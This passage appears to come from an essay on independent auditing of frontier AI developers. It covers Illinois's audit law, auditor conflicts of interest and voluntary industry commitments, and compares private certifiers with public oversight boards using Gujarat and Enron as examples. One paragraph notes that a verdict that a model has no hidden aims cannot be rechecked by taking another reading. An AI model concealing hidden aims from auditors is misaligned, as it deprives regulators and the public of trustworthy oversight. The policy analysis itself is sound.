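Illinois has closed some of the gaps in the old Gujarat system. The developer and the auditor cannot have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor has to disclose any conflicts of interest. But a developer that can't pay more for a good verdict can still hire a different auditor next year, so a strict auditor risks losing future work.

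The auditor has a right to all materials she reasonably needs, including the unredacted versions of what the developer publishes, but the developer may make her work on its premises and restrict her from taking notes or copying documents. These limits protect trade secrets and security, but they could make her work hard to repeat later. According to DLA Piper (2026), no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted report, although the developer must keep a copy.

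The auditor also checks only whether the developer has complied with the Act's section on safety frameworks, not whether the model is safe. Compliance includes following a framework the developer wrote itself, so an auditor could honestly confirm that a company followed weak rules. A company that skips the audit risks a fine of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that, which is small compared with the revenue of any company the rule covers.

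When Illinois passed its law, neither California nor New York required independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Both required large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* points out that this lets each company write its own policy on outside checks.

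Voluntary commitments give companies still more control. In September 2026, six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press and Forbes reported. Courts can't enforce the accord. Earlier that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies and committed Anthropic to doing this, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same, according to the news agency ANI.

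An embedded evaluator should see much more than one who visits once a year. But she would also get to know the people whose work she judges, and the supplier audits suggest that familiarity makes inspectors lenient. Her access would depend on the company keeping its promise, which could make her cautious even if, like METR, she took no payment for her assessments. A law could reduce this pressure by giving evaluators a right of access that a company can't withdraw after an unwelcome report.

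### For and against private auditors

Supporters of private auditors argue that a government can set safety goals without doing all the technical work itself. Scholl describes a proposal by Fathom, a nonprofit, in which the government would license private organisations to certify AI systems. Developers that chose to take part would get some protection from lawsuits. A certifier that failed to uphold the government's standards could lose its licence. Competition between certifiers is supposed to produce better ways of measuring safety.

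Public bodies also have a poor record in some areas. Raji and colleagues note that the US standards agency tested facial recognition for years without measuring how its accuracy differed between racial groups, and started only after outside researchers exposed the problem. Gujarat turned to private auditors because government inspection seemed to be failing.

Scholl thinks a market in certificates would reward whichever certifier was fastest and cheapest. People who buy a building usually want strict fire inspections, because they don't want it to burn down. But some buyers of AI systems may prefer a lenient certifier if it means more features, since much of the harm from a dangerous system would fall on other people. Assigning certifiers at random would stop developers from shopping for an easy verdict, but Scholl objects that it would also destroy the competition meant to drive innovation.

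That objection seems too strong, because the Gujarat reform stopped auditors from winning clients by being lenient but let them compete to earn more by being accurate. A regulator could similarly assign AI auditors at random and give more work to those who found more planted faults without raising more false alarms. Competition would then favour better methods, provided the planted faults resembled real ones.

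Rechecking an AI auditor's work would be harder to arrange than in Gujarat, where engineers could take a second sample from the same chimney. Nobody can recheck a verdict that a model has no hidden aims by taking another reading. A regulator also couldn't learn about an auditor from hundreds of similar cases, because there are only a few large AI developers. Rechecks would work best for the parts of an audit that someone can repeat, such as rerunning tests, confirming that logs are complete, or reclassifying a random sample of a chatbot's replies.

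Raji and colleagues recommend that a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditors, or that a central fund pay them. They also recommend that a public board oversee the auditors' work. The United States created such a board for financial auditors after the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001. Enron had also been paying its auditor, Arthur Andersen, for consulting. The board sets standards, inspects auditors' work and can impose penalties, but companies still hire and pay their own auditors.
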